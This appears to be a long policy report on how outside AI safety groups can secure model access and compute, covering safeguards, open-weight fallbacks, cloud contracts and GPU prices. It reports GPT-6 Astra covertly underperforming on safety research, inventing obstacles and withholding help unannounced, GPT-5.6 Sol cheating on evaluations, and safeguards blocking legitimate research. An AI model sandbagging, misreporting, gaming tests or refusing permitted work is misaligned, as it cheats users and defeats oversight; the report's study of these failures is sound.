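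A funder's view of the forecast should therefore affect how it divides its money. On the 2028 figures, outsiders would work about 29% more slowly than insiders if their models lagged by three months and 46% more slowly if they lagged by six, which is a manageable disadvantage. A funder that finds the 2029 figures credible should put more effort into securing model access than into buying chips, because by then a group using a model a few months old would contribute very little compared with one using the newest.

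### What the safeguards blocked

Nardo ranked safeguards low partly because no outside safety researcher seemed to be complaining about refusals, but several did so in the replies. A researcher at Redwood Research said cybersecurity safeguards had been a huge problem for its work on AI control, which looks for ways to stop a model doing damage even if it is trying to. The problem had already arisen with Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable refused a broader range of requests. At Forethought, which studies strategy for the arrival of advanced AI, Fable blocked one researcher's work reasonably often over about five days, though the work involved only reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. Biology filters may explain some of those blocks.

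An Apollo employee confirmed that Apollo had no version of Fable without the strict filters on AI research. Someone at METR wrote that always working under those filters would be pretty bad for METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research.

Other users had less trouble. One reported that Fable refused anything about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, even for toy models, but then checked and found fewer refusals than they had remembered. Another had put about two million tokens of interpretability work on small models through Fable without being blocked. These are anecdotes from the first weeks of one model, and Anthropic has since relaxed some of the filters. The Batch reports that Claude Opus 5, unlike Fable, does not hand biology questions to a weaker model. But a group can't plan a year's work around filters that change with each release. Bensinger reported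 that OpenAI has also warned that its checks on Astra "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that relax cybersecurity safeguards for vetted users, but one participant in the discussion could not recall an equivalent for AI research. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should get a version of the model with minimal safeguards. This provision covers evaluation, so it does little to help a group that wants to use the same model to write code.

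METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of what an exception can include. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, to a "railfree" version without safeguards, and to the raw chain of thought. METR used this access to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert would take) that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither number robust.

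OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, although METR says the review changed none of them. METR also said that this kind of evaluation can't establish whether further training is just teaching models to evade the monitors. Finding out requires access to the developer's internal systems, which only embedded evaluators get.

### Using a model and studying one

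METR used its safeguard-free access to study Sol. Nardo's argument is mostly about using models to speed up other research, which calls for a different kind of access. A group that uses a model to do research work needs a strong model, few refusals and high usage limits, but can manage with text input and output. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal essay by an Apollo researcher, lists tasks that suit this kind of access, such as writing tests for other models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and labelling the features that interpretability researchers find inside them.

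Researchers studying a model may need to retrain it, look inside it, or write the start of its answer and see how it continues. One person who replied to Nardo considered this kind of access about as important as access for use. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed giving researchers only as much access as their work requires. There are four main technical options for providing it.

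| Form of access | For using the model | For studying it | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service | Enough for most tasks, within the safeguards | Outward behaviour only | Answers a rival can train on; the researcher's prompts |
| Fine-tuning service | Helps with unusual tasks | How training changes behaviour | Clues to training methods; the researcher's data |
| Access to internals | Little extra benefit | How the model produces its answers | Architecture; the researcher's hypotheses |
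| Secure environment | Like running a private copy | Almost any experiment both sides approve | Whatever passes the check on results |

An ordinary service protects the weights but exposes the model's answers, which a competitor can use to train its own model, a practice known as distillation. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model this way from Claude Fable 5. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute replied that Fable had not been public long enough for that. Developers watch for distillation, so large automated studies may look suspicious to them. The developer also receives every prompt a researcher sends, and Anthropic kept Fable users' data for 30 days. A group investigating a developer may not want that developer to see its test questions.

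A model's text output alone is also weak evidence of what the model is doing. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every monitor that checked only the output. It also cites work arguing that access to outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit.

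With a fine-tuning service, the researcher uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them and keeps that copy on its own machines. A safety researcher can use it to test whether a small amount of training removes a safeguard or plants a hidden behaviour. A criminal could make the same changes, and the way the copy responds to training may reveal something about how the developer trained the original. The method itself is inexpensive. OpenAI charged $120 to fine-tune GPT-3 on a million tokens, according to Anderljung and colleagues. The reply to Nardo on studying models was fairly optimistic about the risks, because developers will want fine-tuning tools that are safe even when an untrustworthy employee uses them. Once developers have those tools, giving access to outsiders who number perhaps a fifth of the staff would add little risk.

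Access to internals means access to activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. The researcher sends code, and the developer runs it alongside the model and returns the results but not the weights. Interpretability research on a closed model requires at least this level of access. But activations reveal how many layers a model has and how wide they are, and Anthropic withholds that kind of architectural detail even from METR. The developer can also read the code and see what the researcher is looking for.

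A secure environment can prevent the host from copying the weights and the developer from watching the experiment. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them on hardware that decrypts them only inside the processor, and only after the hardware has proved that it is running a program both sides have approved. Both sides must agree beforehand on what data may leave the environment, since a researcher who exported enough activations could rebuild part of the model. A flaw in the hardware could expose everything, which is a large risk for a company whose main asset is the weights.

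Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a network of secure hosts where approved reviewers could examine confidential evidence behind published safety claims. The same hosts could hold encrypted models for research. This arrangement would greatly reduce leaks. A funder could pay for such a site, but the research group would still depend on the developer to supply the weights, and the developer could refuse to supply the next version.

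### How far open-weight models are behind

If a developer refuses or withdraws access, the fallback is an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

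Other estimates of the lag are longer. In May, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months on its general capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven months in the same field, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions were secret. The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them to well-known tests. If so, three months is optimistic for research, which rarely resembles a public benchmark.

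Raschka's measure also starts from closed models already on the market. Suppose a developer uses a model for three months before selling it, and open-weight models take three more months to catch up. A group that relies on open weights is then six months behind the developer's staff, and in Nardo's forecast for February 2029 its uplift would be 3.3 instead of 9.

Model weights that are free to download can still be expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes between available and accessible models, and Kimi K3 illustrates the difference. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and a configuration published by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, uses at least 64 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At $2 an hour each, 64 chips would cost about $1.1 million a year, nearly twice Epoch AI's compute grant. On the index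 Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

A group that only wants a model to do work can avoid this expense by paying one of the many companies that host open-weight models. It becomes a customer again, but the hosts compete, and none can stop the others from offering the model. A group that wants to study the model still needs to own or rent chips.

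Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so politics can affect this fallback too. The Trump administration has debated barring American companies from using them, and Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack*. After Kimi K3 came out, more than 270 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open models, and FuneralAI's *Open Models are the United Front of AI* notes that Washington did not ban the model. A law could still forbid a group to use a model it has already downloaded, even though nobody could delete its copy. By Raschka's figures, switching to the best American open-weight model would set the group back another 84 days.

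### Which findings carry over to closed models

Methods developed on open-weight models carry over best to closed ones. If researchers find a way to detect lying from an open-weight model's activations, a developer can try it on a closed model in a few days. Demonstrations that something can happen are also useful. If a researcher shows that ordinary training can teach an open-weight model to hide its mistakes, every developer has a reason to look for the same behavior.

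The rate of a behaviour in one model is a poor guide to its rate in another. Sol cheated at a record level, so a figure from another model, even a fairly strong one, would have predicted its cheating poorly. Successive models from a single company can differ just as much, as OpenAI found when it compared Sol with Astra on safety research. Some behaviours may also appear only in models stronger than any with open weights, so outsiders could not study them until months after the developer had started using those models.

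### Hugging Face and GLM 5.2

The clearest test of the fallback came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The company's security team wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the team first sent the log to frontier models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The Batch names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

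The Hugging Face team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems. The model's licence allows unrestricted use, so the team needed no permission. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model vetted and ready before an emergency, but said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence.

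Andrew Ng's team had a similar experience during a routine security review of its own open-source software. Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to complete the review, so the team finished it with Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2.

Safety researchers who handle dangerous material should expect the same treatment and follow Hugging Face's advice. But the case doesn't show that open-weight models can replace closed ones in research generally. Sorting a long log is a well-defined job that a model several months behind can do well. Hugging Face also had spare chips and engineers who run open-weight models for a living, and a small safety group would have to arrange both in advance.

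### When the hired model does worse work

Access to the strongest model doesn't guarantee good work from it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was quietly underperforming on safety research. Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers had noticed Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. A project to evaluate sabotage by models was stuck for days until the team switched to another model.

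According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code. The tasks in each pair differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which presented the work either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work was presented as safety research and 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. If both versions of a task use about the same number of tokens, a group that pays by the token would pay 1.6 times as much for each completed item of safety research as for each item of capabilities research.

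Explicit refusals accounted for little of this. OpenAI removed successive groups of attempts from the comparison and measured what was left:

| Attempts removed | Remaining gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also those with a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those with any ethical doubt in the chain of thought | 0.75 |

Astra's doubts about the tasks therefore seem closely connected with the poor work, though the comparison doesn't prove that they caused it. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and grew as training continued. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, but it found no evidence of a deliberate plan to obstruct safety research. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, suggested that safety research resembles what models learn to refuse, but not closely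 enough to trigger a refusal. His explanation fits the evidence well, since red-teaming and training models to evade monitors look harmful out of context.

In OpenAI's daily internal use, GPT-6.2 Astra's chain of thought contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rate of underperformance is probably higher, because the model rarely wrote such decisions down. Mowshowitz reports that Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

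Outsiders would have difficulty noticing any of this. OpenAI had the chains of thought, the records of its employees' sessions and an older model for comparison, and its monitors still mostly missed the problem. An ordinary customer doesn't get the raw chain of thought and would see only that a project was going slowly. Keltan, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit, complained in September that Astra put subtle mistakes into videos about AI risk but not into work for a youth arts charity. That is one person's impression, and Keltan admits to disliking OpenAI, but the complaint came before OpenAI published its findings.

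A group that relies on AI labour can run a small version of OpenAI's test by giving the model the same task with a neutral description and comparing the results. It should also repeat a sample of the work with another developer's model and include some tasks whose answers the group already knows. Even a weaker open-weight model is useful here, because the group can read its full chain of thought and keep the same version throughout the project.

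## Renting or owning hardware, and who can withdraw it

A group that studies open-weight models, or keeps one ready as a fallback, needs chips to run them. It can get them in four ways: use cloud credits from a donor, rent chips by the hour, reserve a fixed number for a fixed term, or buy chips and put them in someone else's data centre. In the last arrangement, called colocation, the customer owns the machines and pays the building's operator for power, cooling and a network connection.

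| Arrangement | Who can stop the work | How it would usually happen |
|---|---|---|
| Donated credits | The donor, and the cloud company that accepts the credits | The credits run out or expire and the donor doesn't renew them |
| On-demand rental | The cloud company, and in effect any customer who takes the last free chips | The group shuts down a machine overnight and can't get another in the morning |
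| Reserved rental | The cloud company, within the limits of the contract | The company suspends the account, or gives notice |
| Owned chips in a rented building | The building's operator | The operator cuts the power or ends the lease on the space |

Owned chips are the hardest to take away for good, because the operator can't hand them to another customer, so owning protects better than renting against a long shortage. But a group that loses its building has to find another with enough power, then ship and reconnect the machines, which could easily take weeks. A group that rents can be working again the next day if a second host has chips free, so having accounts with two hosts is better protection against a sudden suspension.

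### What the contract lets the host do

A host's contract lets it suspend a customer it believes has broken its acceptable-use policy, and the host usually acts before hearing the customer's side. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending it over its users' violent posts. A safety group is more likely to alarm a host than most customers of its size are, because it may be writing malware to test a filter or training a model to deceive. The group should describe such experiments to the host before signing and get written permission. It should also ask the host to call a named person before suspending anything, except in an emergency.

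The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) restricts the use of its shared cluster much more than a commercial cloud would. CAIS's *New Project Approval Form* limits users to approved projects on the safety of machine learning. Anyone who works on something else faces "temporary or permanent suspension of their access to the cluster". CAIS also excludes research that makes models safer only by making them more capable. A user could therefore lose access for lawful and harmless work that is off topic, whereas a commercial host would have little reason to care about the topic.

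Hosts also check who their customers are and can see some of what they do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies should help governments enforce AI rules by keeping records on customers, verifying their activities and cutting off those who break the rules. The paper argues that a host could probably use the billing records and basic usage data it already has to distinguish training from inference and measure how much compute a job used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the host couldn't tell what went into the training or whether the customer had run a particular evaluation. Renting chips is therefore considerably more private than using a closed model's API.

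One of the paper's examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. A researcher testing whether a model can copy itself from machine to machine would produce much the same signals. Heim and colleagues were concerned with jobs costing tens of millions of dollars or more, so most safety groups would fall well below their threshold. In January 2025, President Trump revoked their main legal example, President Biden's order requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers. Still, before moving work to a host, a group with staff or collaborators abroad should ask what documents the host wants from them.

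Resale clauses can matter a lot, even to a nonprofit. A group with a reserved rental normally pays for the whole term whether or not it uses the chips, so if its project ends early, it will want to pass the remaining months to another group. A funder that rents a cluster for several groups needs the host to let outsiders log in. A host could treat either as resale, so the contract should allow the renter to transfer its reservation to another nonprofit and to give collaborators access.

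If the host goes bankrupt, US law generally allows it to reject contracts that both sides are still performing. A tenant that had paid a year in advance would then have to claim its prepaid rent alongside the other unsecured creditors. A group that owns its chips would keep them, although it might need the court's permission to remove them from the building. The group should have invoices and serial numbers to prove which machines it owns.

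A host can also change owners. xAI built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train its own model, Grok. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* that by May 2026 Elon Musk had merged xAI into SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public and wanted to present itself as a cloud business. A tenant should be able to leave without penalty if a frontier developer, or a developer's large shareholder, takes control of the host.

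The clause on returning data needs to allow enough time for copying. The CAIS cluster had 870 terabytes of storage, according to CAIS. Copying that much data over a steady one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 80 days, nearly all of a 90-day notice period, while copying the weights of Kimi K3 would take three and a half hours. A group should ask the host to keep storage readable for a set time after the chips stop, including during a suspension, when the group is most likely to need it. Even if the host agrees to this, keeping a second copy of the code, the data and the most important checkpoints at another company is an inexpensive way to protect against losing them.

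### SpaceX's right to take back Colossus

In 2026, a dispute over a very large compute lease drew attention to withdrawal clauses. In February, Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". In May, SpaceX leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, and Musk said on X that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps for humanity. He added that SpaceX kept the right to take its chips back from any company whose AI harmed humanity. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the posts on his blog, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new form of supply chain risk. Roytburg noted that the formal announcement contained no such condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

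The two companies' securities filings describe a broader right. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, set out how each company had reported the terms:

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's registration statement, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
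| First date for giving notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Who can cancel, and how | Either side, 90 days' notice | Either side, 90 days' notice |

According to Anthropic's filing, "each agreement may be cancelled by either party upon 90 days' advance written notice". Neither side has to give a reason, so once the initial periods have passed, SpaceX could take back the chips because Claude had harmed humanity, because Grok needed them or because another customer offered more. Musk's condition would give SpaceX more power to withdraw the chips only if it applied during the initial periods or allowed SpaceX to act in less than 90 days.

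Musk said at the end of May that SpaceX had asked for the short lease term, and he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp". But he said that if compute became very tight, "we might need it back at some point", according to Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*. A few days later, SpaceX had to explain to the US securities regulator why it hadn't filed the agreements in full. In a letter that Cape Fear Advisors quote, SpaceX said that its business didn't depend on the agreements, that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", and that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models.

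By mid-November nobody had reported a cancellation notice, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The contract would end by mid-2027, according to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts that had circulated on X. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. If either side gave notice as early as it could, the agreements would end between April and June 2027.

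Anthropic has firmer contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Infobae reports that these mostly can't be cancelled unless one side seriously breaches them and fails to correct it. In exchange, Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. It needs the SpaceX chips because it can't get enough from those suppliers soon enough. Much of the capacity due later depends on other companies' financing, buildings or approvals, and Cape Fear Advisors point out in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) that SpaceX could leave before replacement capacity arrives.

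A small tenant should therefore check first whether the host can end the contract without cause, and then look for vaguely worded moral conditions. Anthropic was paying SpaceX more than a billion dollars a month, yet after the first few months SpaceX could end the contract with 90 days' notice. A group renting 34 chips will probably have to choose among standard terms, but it can at least choose a reservation that lasts as long as the experiment and that the host can end early only for a breach. It can also insist on a refund of unused rent.

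The small group could replace its rented hardware more easily than Anthropic could, because many companies can supply 34 chips, whereas Colossus 1 is equivalent to about a quarter of all the compute Anthropic had in use at the end of 2025. This advantage shrinks in a shortage, when a host with a waiting list loses nothing by dropping a small customer. If SpaceX took Colossus 1 back, Anthropic would look for replacements in the same rental market as everyone else. Groups that rent no chips could also be affected, because Anthropic might have to tighten Claude's usage limits.

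### Cloud companies that own shares in developers

A group that moves from a developer's premises to a commercial cloud will often be renting from a company that owns part of a developer. When Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. At the offer price, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its share to 23.6% if it could convert them all. Microsoft and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in a private sale at the offer price. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

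Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The cloud companies have more influence as suppliers and distributors. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon over the next seven to ten years. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

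Anthropic warned investors that these cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested", and may learn things about Anthropic that help them compete with it. It called the conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said the deals create deep conflicts of interest. These warnings deserve attention, but a company selling shares has to disclose every serious risk it can think of, and none of the warnings Lichtenberg quotes describes a cloud company actually withholding chips or misusing what it had learned.

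The risk to a safety group is different from the risk to Anthropic. Suppose a group renting from Google is about to publish evidence that Claude is dangerous. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Google about $1.5 billion, roughly 2,500 times a $600,000 compute budget, so losing the group's business would not deter Google from cutting off its compute. But Google also sells a competing model and might welcome the finding. And a cloud company caught punishing a customer for its research would frighten much larger customers, some of whom also compete with it.

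There is also some evidence that a big cloud company can tolerate work its policies might seem to forbid. CAIS ran its cluster on Oracle's cloud, and researchers used it to break the safeguards of GPT-4 and strip those of Meta's Llama 2, then published the work. But this is only one host and a few studies from 2023, when companies worried less about such research. The nearest thing to evidence of interference is Musk's posts, in which he made the supply of chips depend on his opinion of a tenant's conduct, though he hasn't acted on them.

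Avoiding every host with such ties would be difficult. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own a large part of the world's AI compute, and smaller cloud providers mostly rent out chips from Nvidia, which has invested in Anthropic. A group investigating one developer can more easily avoid that developer's largest shareholders for that project and keep a copy of its work with an unrelated host.

### Shared clusters for safety research

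CAIS set up its cluster because running large models was too expensive and awkward for many researchers outside industry. In 2025 CAIS said the cluster had 256 A100 GPUs and a dedicated support team, all free to approved users. Running continuously, the GPUs would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, enough to train Pythia-1B about 1,300 times.

Approved projects have no cap on GPUs or GPU-hours, but no job may run for more than 48 hours without staff permission, and the scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips. A researcher repeating the Pythia-1B training run on four A100s would have to save the model and restart training eight times over 18 days, or ask for an exception. Lead researchers can add four collaborators and must report progress three times a year, after the main conference deadlines. They can request at most two four-month periods of access before applying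 for an extension, which is short compared with a doctorate.

The cluster's output is impressive for its size. CAIS lists dozens of projects, including a method for automatically bypassing the guardrails of GPT-4 and other models, a simple lie detector for language models, and an assessment of GPT models that won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Another paper showed that a model trained on sentences like "A is B" doesn't automatically learn that B is A. The list doesn't show how much of this work depended on the cluster. The Llama 2 study needed only a few hundred dollars of compute to cut the model's refusal rate for harmful requests to below 1%, so the researchers could probably have rented the chips themselves.

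The CAIS cluster has become harder for outsiders to use. By 2025 CAIS was accepting new outside applications only from researchers with a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt. In late 2026 it listed 80 A100s, less than a third of the earlier number. Because CAIS rented its 256 chips from Oracle, an outside user depended on Schmidt Sciences for eligibility, on CAIS for approval and on Oracle for the machines. A shared cluster spares researchers from negotiating with a cloud company, but it increases the number of organisations that can refuse them access.

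Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the nonprofit Hofvarpnir Studios to build and maintain a cluster for safety researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Serving a few known groups avoids much of the work of vetting applicants, but it doesn't help researchers elsewhere.

The largest recent gift of compute is for science and AI research in general, so safety groups must compete for it with researchers in fields from biology to chip design. Cherney reported for Reuters in May 2026 that the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang was buying time from the cloud company CoreWeave and donating it to universities and other nonprofits. The donation was worth $108.3 million so far, according to a filing. At $2 per chip per hour, that would keep about 6,200 chips running for a year, 24 times as many as CAIS had at its peak.

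The gift also benefits companies close to the donor. CoreWeave rents out Nvidia's GPUs, Nvidia has supported it in other ways, and Nvidia plans to give some of the recipients free engineering help. This doesn't make the chips less useful to a safety researcher, but the recipients get time on one company's machines instead of money. If CoreWeave suspended a group's account, the group couldn't spend the rest of its gift elsewhere. A funder that donates credits should promise to replace them with cash if the host withdraws.

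### Just Compute

*Just Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a much larger version of the shared cluster. A new nonprofit would raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips and give access to academics and nonprofits working on AI safety, AI ethics and science. Good researchers could then do socially useful work without joining a frontier developer. Donors could earmark their gifts for particular fields, perhaps with a fixed portion going to whatever the nonprofit considered most important. The post also argued that the purchases would slow frontier development by using up some of the world's compute.

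Renting chips would reduce AI developers' supply only slightly. One per cent of the 16 million chips in Epoch AI's count is 160,000, and renting that many at $2 an hour would cost about $2.8 billion a year. Much of the loss would also fall on ordinary cloud customers, since developers can outbid them. For this reason, the author wanted to buy chips directly to reduce the developers' supply. But manufacturers can respond to a large new buyer by making more chips.

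A critic in the comments asked why one organisation should buy chips, run a data centre and assess grant applications, when researchers would surely prefer dollars they could spend on any cloud or on something other than compute. Another commenter answered that GPU-hours may be underpriced today. If AI systems become able to automate valuable research, an hour on a chip will be worth far more, which would benefit a nonprofit that already owned chips but not a fund of cloud credits. A long reservation at a fixed price would also give some protection against rising prices, without the need to run a data centre, as long as the host couldn't cancel it.

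The author conceded that operating a data centre probably made no sense and was "likely way too much overhead". The aims had been to secure a reliable supply and reduce the developers' share. The author still defended a specialist organisation, because it could administer compute efficiently and give donors a clear story. One reader thought that donors would rather pay for their favourite research than for a mixture. Another replied that most large donors have neither the time nor the expertise to choose projects and would gladly let someone else do it. The arguments for a specialist organisation support having a good grant-maker, which wouldn't need to own any chips.

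The objection to running a data centre is convincing, but it doesn't rule out owning chips in someone else's. Anthropic is moving partway in that direction with a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and has partners house and operate them. This separates its hardware commitments from its building commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* explains that Anthropic wants to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. If a company with $125 billion of lease payments ahead of it prefers to let others run the buildings, a nonprofit with a few hundred chips has even less reason to run its own. The nonprofit would need an engineer to look after the machines and a contract that lets it collect them even during a dispute with the building's operator.

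## Budgeting for price rises and shortages

A good contract can stop a host from taking chips away, but it doesn't set the price of renting them after it ends. In October 2026, renting an Nvidia H100 for a year cost 60% more per hour than it had a year earlier, according to figures from SemiAnalysis, a data and consulting firm, cited in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. A safety group on a fixed grant has to plan for another such rise, and for prices falling just after it has committed its money.

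### The market in 2026

The rise followed more than two years of falling prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history, with ranges that cover the middle half of the prices the firm found:

| Period | One-year H100 contract, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
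| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

A 60% rise from the middle of the October 2025 range gives about $2.72, which is still less than most customers paid in 2023. The increase looks large partly because it is measured from the market's low point. Rents for newer chips have risen faster. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

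Small customers had more trouble finding chips than paying for them. Hosts seldom change their on-demand prices, so chips can run out while the listed price stays the same. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. Half the hosts SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none. AI developers were also renewing their leases on older chips, so those chips never came back onto the market.

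Hosts used their stronger position to demand longer commitments. CoreWeave raised its minimum contract from one year to three, according to TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*. The article also repeats Andreessen Horowitz's account of a startup that had signed a contract for GPUs, but whose host delayed delivery by another three months after a larger customer bid triple the price.

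That article's author works for io.net, a marketplace for compute, and wants the British government to buy time on pooled chips. SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges rentals. Both businesses gain when customers worry about shortages. But Hindustan Times describes much the same market from interviews with buyers, who said cloud companies now want multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% paid upfront, and sometimes a guarantor who will pay if the customer can't.

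A safety funder could copy how some investors have responded. One of Y Combinator's startups needed 120 GPUs for two months and couldn't get a suitable contract, so Y Combinator set up a cluster for its startups. Other venture firms guarantee their companies' contracts or employ people to track which hosts have available chips. A guarantee may get a small nonprofit a contract that it couldn't get alone, and costs the funder nothing unless the nonprofit defaults.

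### The cost of one training run

Suppose a group wants to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, after filtering dangerous material out of the data. A standard approximation gives the number of arithmetic operations:

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.1 × 10²²

The 6 counts the operations per parameter for each token, about two to run the model and about four to work out how to adjust it. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum, one H100 would take 5.25 × 10⁷ seconds to do the job, or about 14,600 GPU-hours. With 64 chips, the job would take nine and a half days.

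An index of actual transactions put the rental price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table shows the run's cost at that rate and two higher ones. The last column shows what the group could train if its budget stayed at $40,000 and it kept the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the run | What $40,000 would train |
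|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (October 2026) | $40,000 | 7 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
| $4.38 (60% higher) | $64,000 | 5.5 billion parameters, 395 billion tokens |
| $27.40 (ten times higher) | $400,000 | 2.2 billion parameters, 158 billion tokens |

If prices rise tenfold, the group can still afford to train a model about a third as large, because it can cut both the parameters and the tokens. Many experiments would still be possible, although a result from the smaller model would be weaker evidence about frontier models. The $40,000 covers only a single run in which nothing goes wrong, so a realistic budget also needs money for trial runs and at least one restart.

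The choice of host can affect the bill more than a year's price rise. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs and updated in October 2026, lists H100s for $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai and $5.97 in prepaid blocks from Amazon. The same run would cost about $22,000 at the first price and $87,000 at the second. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists on-demand H100s from the largest cloud companies at up to $12.29 an hour in July, which would bring the bill to $179,000. The cheapest listings may lack the fast links a 64-chip job needs, and Hindustan Times reports that desperate startups have been signing with hosts that have weak security.

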